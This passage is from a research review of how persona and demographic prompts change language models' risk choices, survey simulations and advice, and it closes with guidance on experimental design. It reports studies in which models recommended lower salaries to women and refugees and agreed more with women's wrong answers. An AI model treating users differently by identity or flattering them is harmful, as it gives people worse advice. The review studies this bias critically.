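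A persona effect found in one model may not hold in another. In the Holt–Laury task, two models were more cautious when prompted to act as women, while another leaned towards less caution. Effects on accuracy also vary by model. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared models' accuracy on questions about Igbo culture with and without ten persona prompts. Personas raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 10.4 points and lowered that of GPT-OSS 20B by 8.5, although GPT-OSS returned many empty answers, which may explain part of the drop. The frontier models' accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points.

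### Persona effects as changes in log odds

The most systematic test is *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It used 287 short persona statements covering 57 attributes, from gender, age and country to sleep quality, occupation and risk tolerance. Each prompt contains one statement and a question with two possible answers, A and B. The questions cover opinions, decisions (such as whether to join a neighborhood clean-up or visit an exhibition) and judgments of another person's behavior.

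They define a persona effect as the change in the log odds of answer A when one attribute changes and the rest of the prompt stays the same:

effect = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the probability of A under one persona and p₂ is its probability under the other. Suppose a model chooses the safer of two options with probability 70% under a female persona and 60% under a male one. The log odds are 0.85 and 0.41, so the effect is 0.44. A rise from 89% to 99% is also ten percentage points, but the effect is 2.50, because the odds go from about 8:1 to 99:1.

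### What training does to the effects

Zhou and colleagues measured these effects in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Tülu, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Each pair consists of a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and a version with further training. If an effect is x in the base model and y in the trained one, the gain g is the multiplier that connects them:

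y = g × x

If training raises an effect from 0.2 to 0.5, the gain is 2.5. A gain between 0 and 1 means that training weakened the effect.

Training might multiply every persona effect by the same number, which Zhou and colleagues call shared scaling. Or it might strengthen some effects and weaken others, in which case each attribute needs its own gain for each of the three kinds of question, 171 in all. They estimated the gains on 181 questions and used them to predict the trained model's effects on 45 new ones. The score for a set of predictions ŷ is

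Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting that personas have no effect at all scores 0.

In two of the seven pairs, separate multipliers predicted the trained model's persona effects significantly better than a single shared multiplier, raising Q² by 0.031 in OLMo-3 and 0.013 in Qwen2.5. Even in OLMo-3, the typical error fell only from 1.054 to 1.010 in log odds. So training changes some persona effects more than others, but a single multiplier predicts the trained model's effects almost as well as separate ones.

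In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, strengthened persona effects in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but it weakened the effect of gender on all three types of question. Preference training (DPO) then strengthened the effects fairly evenly, by a factor of 1.8 overall, so gender probably stayed weak relative to other attributes. This fits the view that gender labels do little by themselves, but it comes from one model. It also shows why how strongly a model responds to personas overall is a poor guide to how strongly it responds to gender.

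### Borrowing a pattern from another model

Training seems to affect different models differently. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the gains from one model pair carry over to another, using all 42 possible transfers among seven pairs. They applied the source pair's gains to the target's base effects and fitted one number, the amplitude, to make the whole pattern stronger or weaker. The transferred gains predicted worse than shared scaling in 40 of the 42 transfers, and significantly worse in 29.

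An invented example shows how borrowing can do harm. Suppose gender and religion each have an effect of 1 in two base models. Training multiplies the gender effect by 1.5 and the religion effect by 0.5 in the source, and does the reverse in the target:

| | Gender | Religion | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effect in the trained target | 0.5 | 1.5 | – |
| Prediction from shared scaling | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
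| Prediction from the borrowed pattern, best amplitude (0.6) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Shared scaling treats both attributes the same way and is moderately inaccurate for each. The borrowed pattern adds a difference between them that has the wrong sign, and scaling it by a positive amplitude cannot reverse that sign.

The losses in 40 out of 42 cases were generally small. The median loss was 1.9 points of Q², when shared scaling scored between 62 and 79. Zhou and colleagues also tried a more flexible version, with two adjustable numbers that allow the borrowed pattern to be left out if it doesn't help. This version had no significant losses, but its median improvement over shared scaling was only 0.03 points. The borrowed pattern therefore added almost nothing to what a single multiplier fitted to the target already provided.

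These transfers concern how training changes persona effects. Zhou and colleagues also tested the broader question of whether the effects themselves are alike in different models, by using one trained model's effects, multiplied by one fitted number, to predict another's. The median Q² was 0.47, with a range from 0.38 to 0.70. The highest score was for predicting Llama-3.1 from Tülu, which started from the same base model. So persona effects in different models have a good deal in common, but about half of their squared size is specific to the model.

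That average may not describe gender well. The scoring gives each of the 12 categories of attribute equal weight, so gender counts for one thirty-sixth of the total. Large effects also dominate any sum of squares, and the most responsive attributes in Qwen2.5 were mostly values and attitudes. The overall score would therefore barely change if models disagreed completely about how a woman answers.

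### Rewording the prompt

A new wording can change persona effects within a single model. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the prompt so that it described the persona in the third person, as the profile of a respondent, instead of addressing the model as "you". They then tried to predict the effects under the new wording in three ways: by reusing the old effects unchanged, by multiplying them all by one fitted number, and by fitting a separate gain for each attribute and type of question. These are the Q² scores for the trained models:

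| Model | Old effects unchanged | Old effects rescaled | Separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.685 | 0.715 | 0.749 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3 | 0.279 | 0.810 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.779 |
| Tülu | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.839 |

In all six models, rescaling the old effects with newly fitted gains worked significantly better than reusing them unchanged. The unchanged effects worked by far the worst for Qwen3, but rescaling fixed most of the problem, so the new wording had mainly changed how strongly Qwen3 responded to personas overall. In the other models, the old effects predicted most of the new ones. After rescaling, they scored between 0.70 and 0.82, well above the median of 0.47 for predicting one model's effects from another's. On this evidence, switching models changes persona effects more than rewording the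 prompt does.

Rewording also made the old pattern worse at predicting the effects of training. In all six pairs the researchers tested, gains estimated under the new wording beat the old pattern with one adjustable amplitude by 0.8 to 3.9 points. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt did less harm, and a pattern learned under one country label often remained useful under another. With eight questions per attribute, fitting new gains from scratch did worse than reusing the old pattern in every setting, but with 64 it did better in every setting.

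The damage from rewording is easy to miss because the gains under two wordings can look nearly identical. When Zhou and colleagues changed both the wording and the examples, the old and new gains had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Most of that similarity came from a shared average, and without it the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. Weeber and colleagues similarly found that average responses were strongly correlated across different cues to a user's identity, but the differences between groups changed with the cue. Persona research is about those differences, so a high overall correlation between two wordings is weak evidence that a persona effect holds under both.

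Adding more information about the person weakens an attribute's effect much further. Zhou and colleagues inserted one trait, such as risk tolerance or empathy, into a long profile of a synthetic person, or replaced one of the profile's values or beliefs. In the base models, the attribute then had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had when it was alone in the prompt. In the three trained models for which they report a figure, it had roughly 9% to 13%. Some effects were so small that rounding in the computer's arithmetic mattered, and in the base version of Qwen2.5 the rounding error was larger than the effect. The researchers didn't insert gender or age into the profiles, but if those labels behave the same way, a test with the single line "You are a woman" greatly overstates the effect of gender in a detailed biography.

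Another experiment combined a country, either the United States or India, with a stated preference about risk, planning or social life. In Tülu, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, training reduced the country's influence on questions relevant to the preference, compared with its influence on other questions. Training had the opposite effect in Qwen3.5 and no clear effect in OLMo-3 or Llama-3.1. Whether a stated preference displaces a demographic label seems to depend on the model, so asking users what they want may not always stop a model from guessing based on their group.

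### Responsive models and human answers

How much a model's answers change with the persona may be a poor guide to how well it simulates people. Zhou and colleagues compared the base and trained versions of eight models, including Mistral, on American opinion surveys, using a person's age group or sex as the persona. In six of the eight comparisons, the version whose answers changed more with the persona matched the human answers less well.

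They measured the mismatch with cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If 60% of a group agree with a statement and the model assigns agreement a 60% probability, the loss is 0.67. At 99%, the loss is 1.85. For Qwen2.5, choosing the more responsive version raised the loss by 1.26, about as much as moving from 60% to 99% in this example.

Most of this extra loss came from extreme probabilities. Zhou and colleagues divided each version's log odds by one number, chosen to fit human answers on other questions, and the extra loss fell to 0.005 or less in every comparison. (In the example, dividing the log odds of 99% by 11 gives a probability of 60%.) This correction makes a model's predictions less extreme, but it can't change which group the model predicts will agree more. On separate questions, the trained models correctly predicted the direction of a difference between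 two groups 57% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Answers from one half of the human respondents correctly predicted the direction in the other half 95% of the time. Those groups differed in religious attendance, marital status, volunteering or living in a metropolitan area, so the figures don't show how often models get the direction of gender or age differences wrong.

The more responsive version was always the trained one, so the study can't separate the effect of responsiveness from training's other effects, including making a model more confident in its answers. The study shows that responsiveness is an unsafe basis for choosing a model, but not that responsiveness itself makes a simulation worse.

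The study's models are also all small compared with current commercial ones, and two of the seven pairs share a base model, so the 42 transfers are not 42 independent tests. The researchers had the models choose between A and B and measured the probabilities of those two letters, which can differ from what a model writes when it answers freely. None of the questions asked for a confidence rating or offered the kind of lotteries used in economics. The study gives good reason to retest findings about confidence and gambling on new models and wordings, but it doesn't show whether those findings would hold.

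### Surveys, lotteries and the advice a model gives

An effect that holds across models and wordings might still be confined to one task. Persona studies usually measure risk-taking with lotteries and assume that a model that gambles more will also take or recommend more risks elsewhere. But when Fish and colleagues tested models in their default character, survey answers predicted how risky a model's advice was, and lottery choices did not. Their main analysis covered only 29 of the 54 models they started with, because the rest made too many errors in economic reasoning or gave inconsistent answers.

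Each model wrote advice on 508 real-life dilemmas, and another model judged which of two pieces of advice was riskier. The models also rated pairs of replies, one from the fairly adventurous Grok 4.20 and one from the more cautious GPT 5.6 Terra. Of the 547 human participants, 254 rated replies to their own dilemmas, and the other 293 wrote advice for someone else. This is how much of the variation in preference for the riskier reply each test explained:

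| | Risk survey (DOSPERT) | Small lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| 254 people | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 29 models | 27.8% | 4.7% |

The survey was a significant predictor for both people and models, but the lotteries were not significant predictors for either. Neither test predicted how risky people's own advice was.

Fish and colleagues conclude that surveys have "amplified predictive power" in models. Part of the amplification may come from measuring models more precisely than people. A model's score averages its ratings over all 508 dilemmas, with several repetitions. Each person rated replies to only two dilemmas, so random variation in those ratings would hide much of any real relationship.

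The models also came from only six companies, and models from the same company tend to resemble one another. When the scores that Fish and colleagues list are used to compare each model only with others from its own company, the slope for preferring risky advice falls from 0.53 to 0.09, so that result mostly reflects differences between companies. The slope for giving risky advice rises from 0.46 to 0.69. These slopes are rough because no company has more than ten models in the analysis, but they suggest that the finding about the advice models give is more reliable than the one about the advice they prefer.

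The effect is not large, though. Models recommended the riskier course about 5 percentage points more often for each extra point they scored on the seven-point survey. The 29 models scored between 2.06 and 3.34, so the expected difference between the most cautious and the most adventurous is about 6.5 percentage points. Five models released after the main data collection roughly followed the same trend.

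The small lotteries offered a choice between a chance of $10 and a sure amount. Many models treated them as arithmetic problems, and 14 of the 29 scored exactly what someone who always picks the higher average payoff would score. Scores varied only a tenth as much among models as among people. Larger prizes, from $1,000 to $1 billion, produced more variety but still didn't predict the advice. For example, most of Anthropic's models gave relatively risk-tolerant answers on the survey but were cautious with large sums. Claude Opus 5 recommended taking a certain $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average.

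This suggests that lotteries are a poor way to measure persona effects, especially when the stakes are small. A null result like the one for Joseph and Kelly may show only that the model can calculate expected values. The same model might still advise a female character to keep her job and a male character to quit. This is an inference, because Fish and colleagues compared different models and assigned no personas, whereas a persona study compares one model's answers under different personas.

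### What a persona says and what it does

That difference in design could matter a great deal. Companies may train some models in ways that make both their survey answers and their advice favor risk, while a persona prompt may change only the survey answers. A correlation between the two across models therefore doesn't show that a persona prompt would change both.

The effect of a personality prompt on a model's self-description may not carry over to its behavior. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models questionnaires and behavioral tasks. A prompt to be agreeable strongly raised the models' self-rated agreeableness but had no significant effect on how often they gave up their own answer to agree with a user. Without such prompts, only about 24% of the associations between self-reported traits and behavior were significant. Just over half of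 those had the same direction as in people, about what would be expected by chance.

Broad traits predict specific behavior poorly in people too, so questions about a specific task might predict behavior better. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models what they intended to do in specific tasks, including the Columbia Card Task, in which a player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, winning money for good cards and losing it for bad ones. When the questions and the game were in the same conversation, stated intentions correlated at 0.22 with the number of cards turned. In separate conversations the correlation was 0.12, but the difference was not statistically significant.

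They then gave the models 30 character descriptions that varied in demographics, occupation and personality. Across the tasks, the characters generally made self-reports more consistent between conversations, but didn't make behavior match the self-reports. In the card game, the link between intentions and choices was no stronger with characters than without. A model playing a cautious retiree may therefore describe itself as cautious in every conversation but still turn over as many cards as it would when playing another character.

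One possible objection is that a questionnaire and a game are such different prompts that the persona might affect the model differently in each. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) addressed this by directly changing the internal activity of four small open models. They added the same pattern of activity while the model answered a questionnaire and while it played a game. The games were the Columbia Card Task and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which each pump of a balloon earns money until the balloon bursts.

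Some of the patterns came from descriptions of risk-taking people or of broad personality profiles. These changed self-reports by more than the threshold set from random patterns in 31 of 40 tests, but changed behavior by that much in none of 40. Patterns made from the model's own choices in a game changed behavior in all 16 tests, but had only weak and inconsistent effects on self-reports. The separation between self-reports and behavior therefore isn't just a result of how the prompts are written, at least in these models.

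These results weaken the case for replacing lotteries with surveys in persona research. Zeng and colleagues found a large gap between Claude's male and female personas on a risk survey. Fish and colleagues' findings might suggest that Claude's advice would differ too, while the steering and personality studies suggest that the gap could be limited to the survey. Both conclusions are uncertain, because card games are closer to lotteries than to written advice, and a persona that changes what a model writes about itself might also change what it writes to a user. Giving the same male and female personas a survey, lotteries and written dilemmas would show which measures change together.

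An effect may not carry over even between two games about risk. When Kocielnik and colleagues took a pattern made from a model's choices in one game and applied it in the other, it kept only 7% of its effect. If persona effects are as task-specific, a gender difference in a card game would be weak evidence of one in a balloon game, and even weaker evidence of one in career or mortgage advice.

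## What the findings mean for simulated participants and for model evaluation

People put demographic details into prompts to simulate a population, have a model play a role, or get advice for a real person. The same shift in a model's answers can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. If a model makes 0.3 more safe choices in the Holt–Laury task when answering as a woman than as a man, this difference is close to the human gap, and a simulated survey should include it. But if a woman asks the same model whether to gamble, she shouldn't get more cautious advice than a man with the same finances and preferences.

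| Use | Example prompt | What risk choices should reflect | What stated confidence should match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating a population | "You are a 60-year-old woman from Ohio. Answer this survey." | The differences between and within real groups | What such people report, including their overconfidence |
| Playing a role | "You are a chemistry tutor in her sixties." | The character | The model's own accuracy, if anyone relies on the answers |
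| Advising or judging a person | "I am a 60-year-old woman. Which fund should I buy?" | Her finances and wishes | The model's own accuracy |

Simulation and role-play use adopted personas, while advice depends on user attributes.

### Simulating a population

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tests demographic personas directly. It uses 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, politics and trust. Two small open models answered each question once for each respondent, first with no persona and then with up to eight of the respondent's attributes, including gender, age, education, income and religion. The score is the share of answers that exactly match the real respondent's. Random guessing would score 27.3%.

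| Respondents | Llama-2-13B, no persona | Llama-2-13B, persona | Qwen3-4B, no persona | Qwen3-4B, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 37.0% | 36.6% | 39.1% | 39.8% |
| Women | 37.1% | 36.6% | 38.6% | 40.2% |
| Men | 36.9% | 36.6% | 39.6% | 39.5% |
| Low income | 34.7% | 36.6% | 36.9% | 38.5% |
| Medium income | 37.9% | 36.7% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| Never had a job | 39.2% | 30.6% | 38.1% | 35.6% |

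Giving the models eight facts about a person made almost no difference to the overall score. The subgroup results allow 184 comparisons between answers with and without a persona (46 groups, two models and two ways of scoring). Only four are significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly nine expected by chance. These results don't support the abstract's claim that personas significantly worsen performance in many cases.

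Personas did shift errors between groups, though not always to the disadvantage of the worse-off. Without a persona, Llama matched low-income respondents 3.2 points less often than medium-income ones, and with a persona the gap almost disappeared. The match rate fell most among people who had never had a job. Taday Morocho and colleagues note that the biggest shifts tended to occur in small groups, where scores are least reliable. They also ran each prompt only once, and their score can't show whether the simulated groups differ from one another as real groups do.

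Models simulate people more accurately when given more informative descriptions of them. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. It compared the resulting simulations with ones based only on age, gender, race and political ideology, four attributes that earlier studies commonly used. The real participants took the same survey twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer 81% of the time. Dividing the model's accuracy by this consistency gives a normalized accuracy, where 1 means that the model matches participants' answers as often as they repeat them. Simulations based on the interviews scored 0.85, compared with 0.71 for the four attributes and 0.70 for a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves.

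The abstract of a revised version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* gives 74% for demographics alone, 82% for other survey answers, 83% for interviews and 86% for interviews and survey answers together. A researcher may therefore get most of the improvement over demographics from an existing survey, without interviewing anyone.

The improvement may not extend to choices about money. Park and colleagues also had people and models play five economic games, such as dividing a sum with a stranger. The error did not differ significantly between the kinds of description (p = 0.89). None of the games was a lottery, but they resemble lotteries more than political questions do.

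Simulated participants can also greatly exaggerate the result of an experiment. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments with people and with the models. In one, the treatment shifted people's answers by 0.33 standard deviations (SDs), the interview-based models' by 2.97 and the demographic models' by 5.52. In another, the treatment had no significant effect on people or on the interview-based models, but it did on the demographic ones. The effects in people and in the interview-based models correlate at 0.98 across the five experiments, but that figure depends heavily on one experiment with a very large effect in both (9.45 SDs in people and 12.59 in the models). Effects measured in SDs also grow when simulated people are too much alike, as they usually are.

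When a persona prompt can include only a few attributes, it matters which ones. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared six methods of choosing five attributes separately for each survey question. They tested each method on six open models with 80 questions, 20 from each of four American and German surveys. They scored the methods by how closely the distribution of simulated answers matched the distribution of human answers.

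Choosing the five survey answers that correlated most strongly with the question gave the best match. Asking a language model to pick the five did worse, and the smallest models' picks changed a lot between runs. Personas helped most on questions that divide people. All six methods did better than using no persona, though some of that advantage comes automatically from varying the prompts. The study didn't test demographics alone, so it doesn't show how much well-chosen attributes add to them.

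For risk-taking, the correlation method would probably not select gender. The gender gap of 0.17 SDs in the Holt–Laury task is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.08, and almost any answer about saving, insurance or gambling is likely to correlate more strongly with risk-taking. However, the method needs human answers to the question, or to a very similar one, before the simulation starts, and a researcher who already has those answers has less need for simulated ones.

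Other research also supports describing simulated participants by their attitudes rather than their demographics. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) simulated respondents from ten countries with models that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Descriptions of respondents' values, such as their views on religion and authority, predicted average answers better than demographic descriptions did, with the largest gains in countries that training text covers poorly, such as Ghana. The simulated answers still varied much less than real ones until the researchers corrected the spread using human answers to other questions. In *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025), a profile of age, gender, education and job predicted employees' stress correctly only 16.7% of the time, compared with 20%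 for random guessing among the five options.

Researchers should also state which population they are simulating, because otherwise nobody can check the simulated group against the real one. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of persona experiments, found that 43% of the papers it covered targeted an undifferentiated "general population".

### Playing a role

A novelist who asks a model to play a reckless gambler wants reckless choices, and they don't need to match a human average. Personas become a problem when someone relies on what the character says about facts. A chemistry tutor can sound hesitant or brash, but a student will take "I'm 90% sure" as information about the answer.

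Persona prompts may be less of a worry for accuracy than for confidence. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) had four models answer 1,800 questions from the MMLU benchmark after prompts such as "You are a female" or "You are a migrant". They compared pairs of personas by sex, ethnicity and migrant status in each of 18 subjects, making 720 comparisons in all. Five differences in accuracy were significant, and only two remained so after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. But the older ChatGPT-3.5 lost much of its accuracy under some personas, so the result may not hold for every model or persona.

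The female personas of Xu and colleagues differed in confidence, which Sorokovikova and colleagues didn't ask for. If a developer asks for the confidence rating without the persona, the student gets the same number from every character, so even a tutor character meant to sound unsure can report 90%.

### Advising or judging a real person

The studies below vary user attributes, which should change the advice only if they are relevant to the question. Age often is, because a 30-year-old has longer than a 60-year-old to recover from a fall in the stock market. Gender and nationality usually aren't relevant once the prompt includes the person's income, savings and goals.

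Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI for Finance*, tested this with 1,720 invented investors from ten countries. Each profile had a correct risk-tolerance score between −14 and 28, based on age, debts, savings and similar facts. The prompt gave eight models the scoring rules, so they mainly had to apply them and add up the points. Gender and country appeared in the profiles but carried no points, so any difference they made was an error.

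For investors with moderate risk tolerance, GPT-4o's average score ranged from 10.72 for Chinese profiles to 12.32 for Nigerian ones. According to the abstract, GPT-4o gives higher scores to Nigerians and Indonesians, but this is only partly true for Nigerians. Among the most risk-tolerant investors, Nigerian profiles received GPT-4o's lowest average, and across all three levels of risk tolerance Nigeria ranks fifth of the ten countries. Five of the other models gave Nigeria their highest overall average. However, the differences between countries are small. Each model's highest and lowest overall country averages are 0.4 to 1.0 points apart on a 42-point scale.

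The gender results vary even more. Among moderate investors, GPT-4o scored Indian women 1.1 points above Indian men and American men 0.95 above American women. Across all ten countries, women averaged 11.81 and men 11.87. Each country's figure for one gender appears to come from 20 scores, so differences of a point may be noise. Llama 3.1 405B's results are harder to attribute to noise, because it scored men higher in eight of ten countries for moderate investors and women higher in nine of ten for very risk-tolerant ones. Chawla and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences.

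A larger error affected all profiles. For the most cautious investors, whose scores should have averaged about −5, the models' scores were too high by 7 to 12.7 points on average. GPT-4o mini's average for them falls in the range for moderate investors. Part of the error may come from the instructions. According to the paper's description, the correct score rises when someone invests less than 10% of their monthly income and falls when they invest more than 30%, but the prompt adds a point for investing over 20% and deducts one for investing less. This conflict can't explain the differences by country or gender, because it applies to all profiles. An audit should measure correctness as well as equal treatment, because a model could overrate every cautious client's risk tolerance by ten points and still treat women and men identically.

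Salary advice produced clearer differences. Sorokovikova and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user gave a description such as "I am a female" and asked what salary to request for a job in Denver. The jobs were in five fields, at junior and senior level, and each of four models answered each prompt 30 times. Recommended salaries differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons between two kinds of user, whereas chance would produce about 20 such differences. The models often suggested lower salaries to women than to men, and mostly lower salaries to refugees than to other migrants. The researchers then combined the attributes that had received the highest recommendations into one persona and those that had received the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher recommendations than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons.

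The same models' accuracy had hardly changed when they adopted such identities, so a developer who tested only adopted personas would have missed the problem. The bias is not always against women. When users gave an answer to an exam question and asked whether it was right, every significant gender difference was towards more agreement with women. This happened even when their answers were wrong, which meant they got worse feedback.

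Real users differ in both who they are and what they ask. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) separates the two by taking real prompts that don't reveal the writer's gender and adding a label such as "I am a man" at random. In simulations of people who followed the advice, average wealth at 60 was around 5% higher when men had written the prompts. Part of the gender difference came from the prompts and part from the model's reaction to the label. Race labels left the advice essentially unchanged.

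Advice can also differ in what it covers. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) audited financial advice in India and found that advice to women dealt with credit and debt more often than advice to men (28.8% against 20.5%). Men got slightly more risk warnings (57.4% against 53.3%), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.133). When the researchers varied caste as well as gender, the gap was almost the same (55.8% against 51.7%) but was significant (p = 0.001), probably because the sample was larger.

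*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) tests one remedy, which is to rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the model, removing identity cues that don't bear on the task and keeping those that do. The resulting answers were about as good as answers to prompts with no demographic information. The method depends on judging relevance correctly. Deleting a client's age from a question about pensions, for example, would make the advice worse.

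### A test of a persona effect

To find out whether a gender label changes a model's choices, a researcher should begin with the least specific prompt and add one thing at a time. The numbers of safe choices here are invented:

| Condition | Example | Safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | The lottery task alone | 4.0 |
| Neutral persona | "You are a person." | 5.0 |
| Placebo | "You are a person born on a Tuesday." | 5.2 |
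| Matched pair | "You are a man." | 5.2 |
| Matched pair | "You are a woman." | 5.5 |

The result for the woman persona differs from the result with no persona by 1.5 points, but 1 point of that comes from having any persona at all. The gender effect is the 0.3-point difference between the woman and man personas, whose prompts must otherwise be identical.

A difference of 0.3 is not unusual if the placebo groups, people born on a Tuesday and people born on a Thursday, also differ by 0.3. *Compared to What?* (2026) applies this idea to a medical triage study that had found effects of patients' gender. It compares each gender edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text, and finds their effects statistically indistinguishable.

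Next, the researcher should repeat the whole comparison with several persona wordings, such as "You are a woman", "Answer as a female participant" and a third-person profile. Persona effects often change with the wording, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that results also differ depending on whether names, dialect, earlier conversations or explicit labels convey a user's identity. The order of the information can matter too, as *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) acknowledges about its profiles, which list 31 attributes in a fixed order.

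Researchers also need to reverse the order of the answer options. Suppose a model picks the safer lottery 70% of the time as a woman and 60% as a man when that lottery is option A. With the options swapped, it picks the safer lottery 50% of the time as a woman and 60% as a man. Averaged over both orders, the two personas are equally cautious, and the female persona only makes the model choose option A more often. A researcher who used only one order would have reported a gender difference in risk aversion.

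Every effect should keep its sign, for instance by always subtracting the man's safe choices from the woman's. Absolute differences are misleading because chance differences in opposite directions can't cancel out. If the label has no effect and each persona's result is the average of 35 runs with an SD of 1.5 safe choices, the two averages will still typically differ by about 0.29, which is nearly the size of the human gap.

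The researcher should then calculate uncertainty over questions and wordings instead of individual replies. Replies to the same prompt resemble one another, so each adds less information than a reply to a new prompt. With m replies per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the usual correction divides the number of replies by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, applies this correction to its own data. The study collected 8,830 replies to 350 prompts, about 25 per prompt, with a correlation of 0.171 between replies to the same prompt. This gives a divisor of 5.15, so the replies are equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the study's published confidence intervals should be about 2.3 times as wide. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) addresses a related problem by resampling whole respondents, with all their answers, and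 also corrects for the number of group differences it tests.

For a simulation, the last step is to compare the signed effect with that of real people on the same task, with the same hypothetical payoffs. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) states that no sample size is enough if the model's bias is at least as large as the effect a researcher wants to detect. For example, a model that gets the gender gap wrong by 0.3 safe choices can't be used to tell whether a human gap of 0.3 exists, because more runs would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

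An audit of advice should test whether the model gives the same advice to clients who differ only in gender, when gender is irrelevant to the question. This standard applies even if human advisers treat women and men differently.

### How many trials are enough

Take a researcher who wants to detect a gap of 0.3 safe choices between a female and a male persona. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the number of independent trials needed per persona is

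n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where s is the SD of the number of safe choices and d is the gap to detect. If s is 1.5, then n = 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 0.09 = 392. With 35 trials per persona, the number that Mazyaki and colleagues ran, the smallest gap the test can reliably detect is about 1.0, more than three times as large.

The SD of 1.5 is an assumption, and the number of trials needed depends heavily on it. If the model's answers have an SD of only 0.5, 44 trials per persona are enough. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends estimating the variation from a pilot with the model, because figures from human participants can be far off.

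A small SD across runs doesn't make the conclusion more general. If a model always makes five safe choices as a man and six as a woman, the SD for each persona is zero. A few runs are enough to establish the gap for that prompt, but a thousand more wouldn't show whether it holds for other prompts. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated replies to one prompt may be independent draws from the model's output, but they are not like answers from different people.

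The cost of ignoring this is easy to calculate. Assume that the gender effect itself varies between wordings with an SD of 0.4 (another invented figure), and that the researcher uses each wording for both personas. The standard error of the average effect is then

√(0.4² / w + 2 × 1.5² / (w × k))

with w wordings and k runs of each wording per persona. Multiplying it by 2.8 gives the smallest average effect that the test can detect 80% of the time:

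| Wordings | Runs per wording | Runs per persona | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 392 | 392 | 1.16 |
| 14 | 28 | 392 | 0.42 |
| 28 | 28 | 784 | 0.30 |

With a single wording, even an unlimited number of runs couldn't bring the figure below 1.12. Spreading the same 392 runs over 14 wordings takes no extra computing and makes the test almost three times as sensitive. The same reasoning applies to the lotteries, so researchers who want to draw conclusions about risk-taking in general should vary the payoffs as well as the wording.
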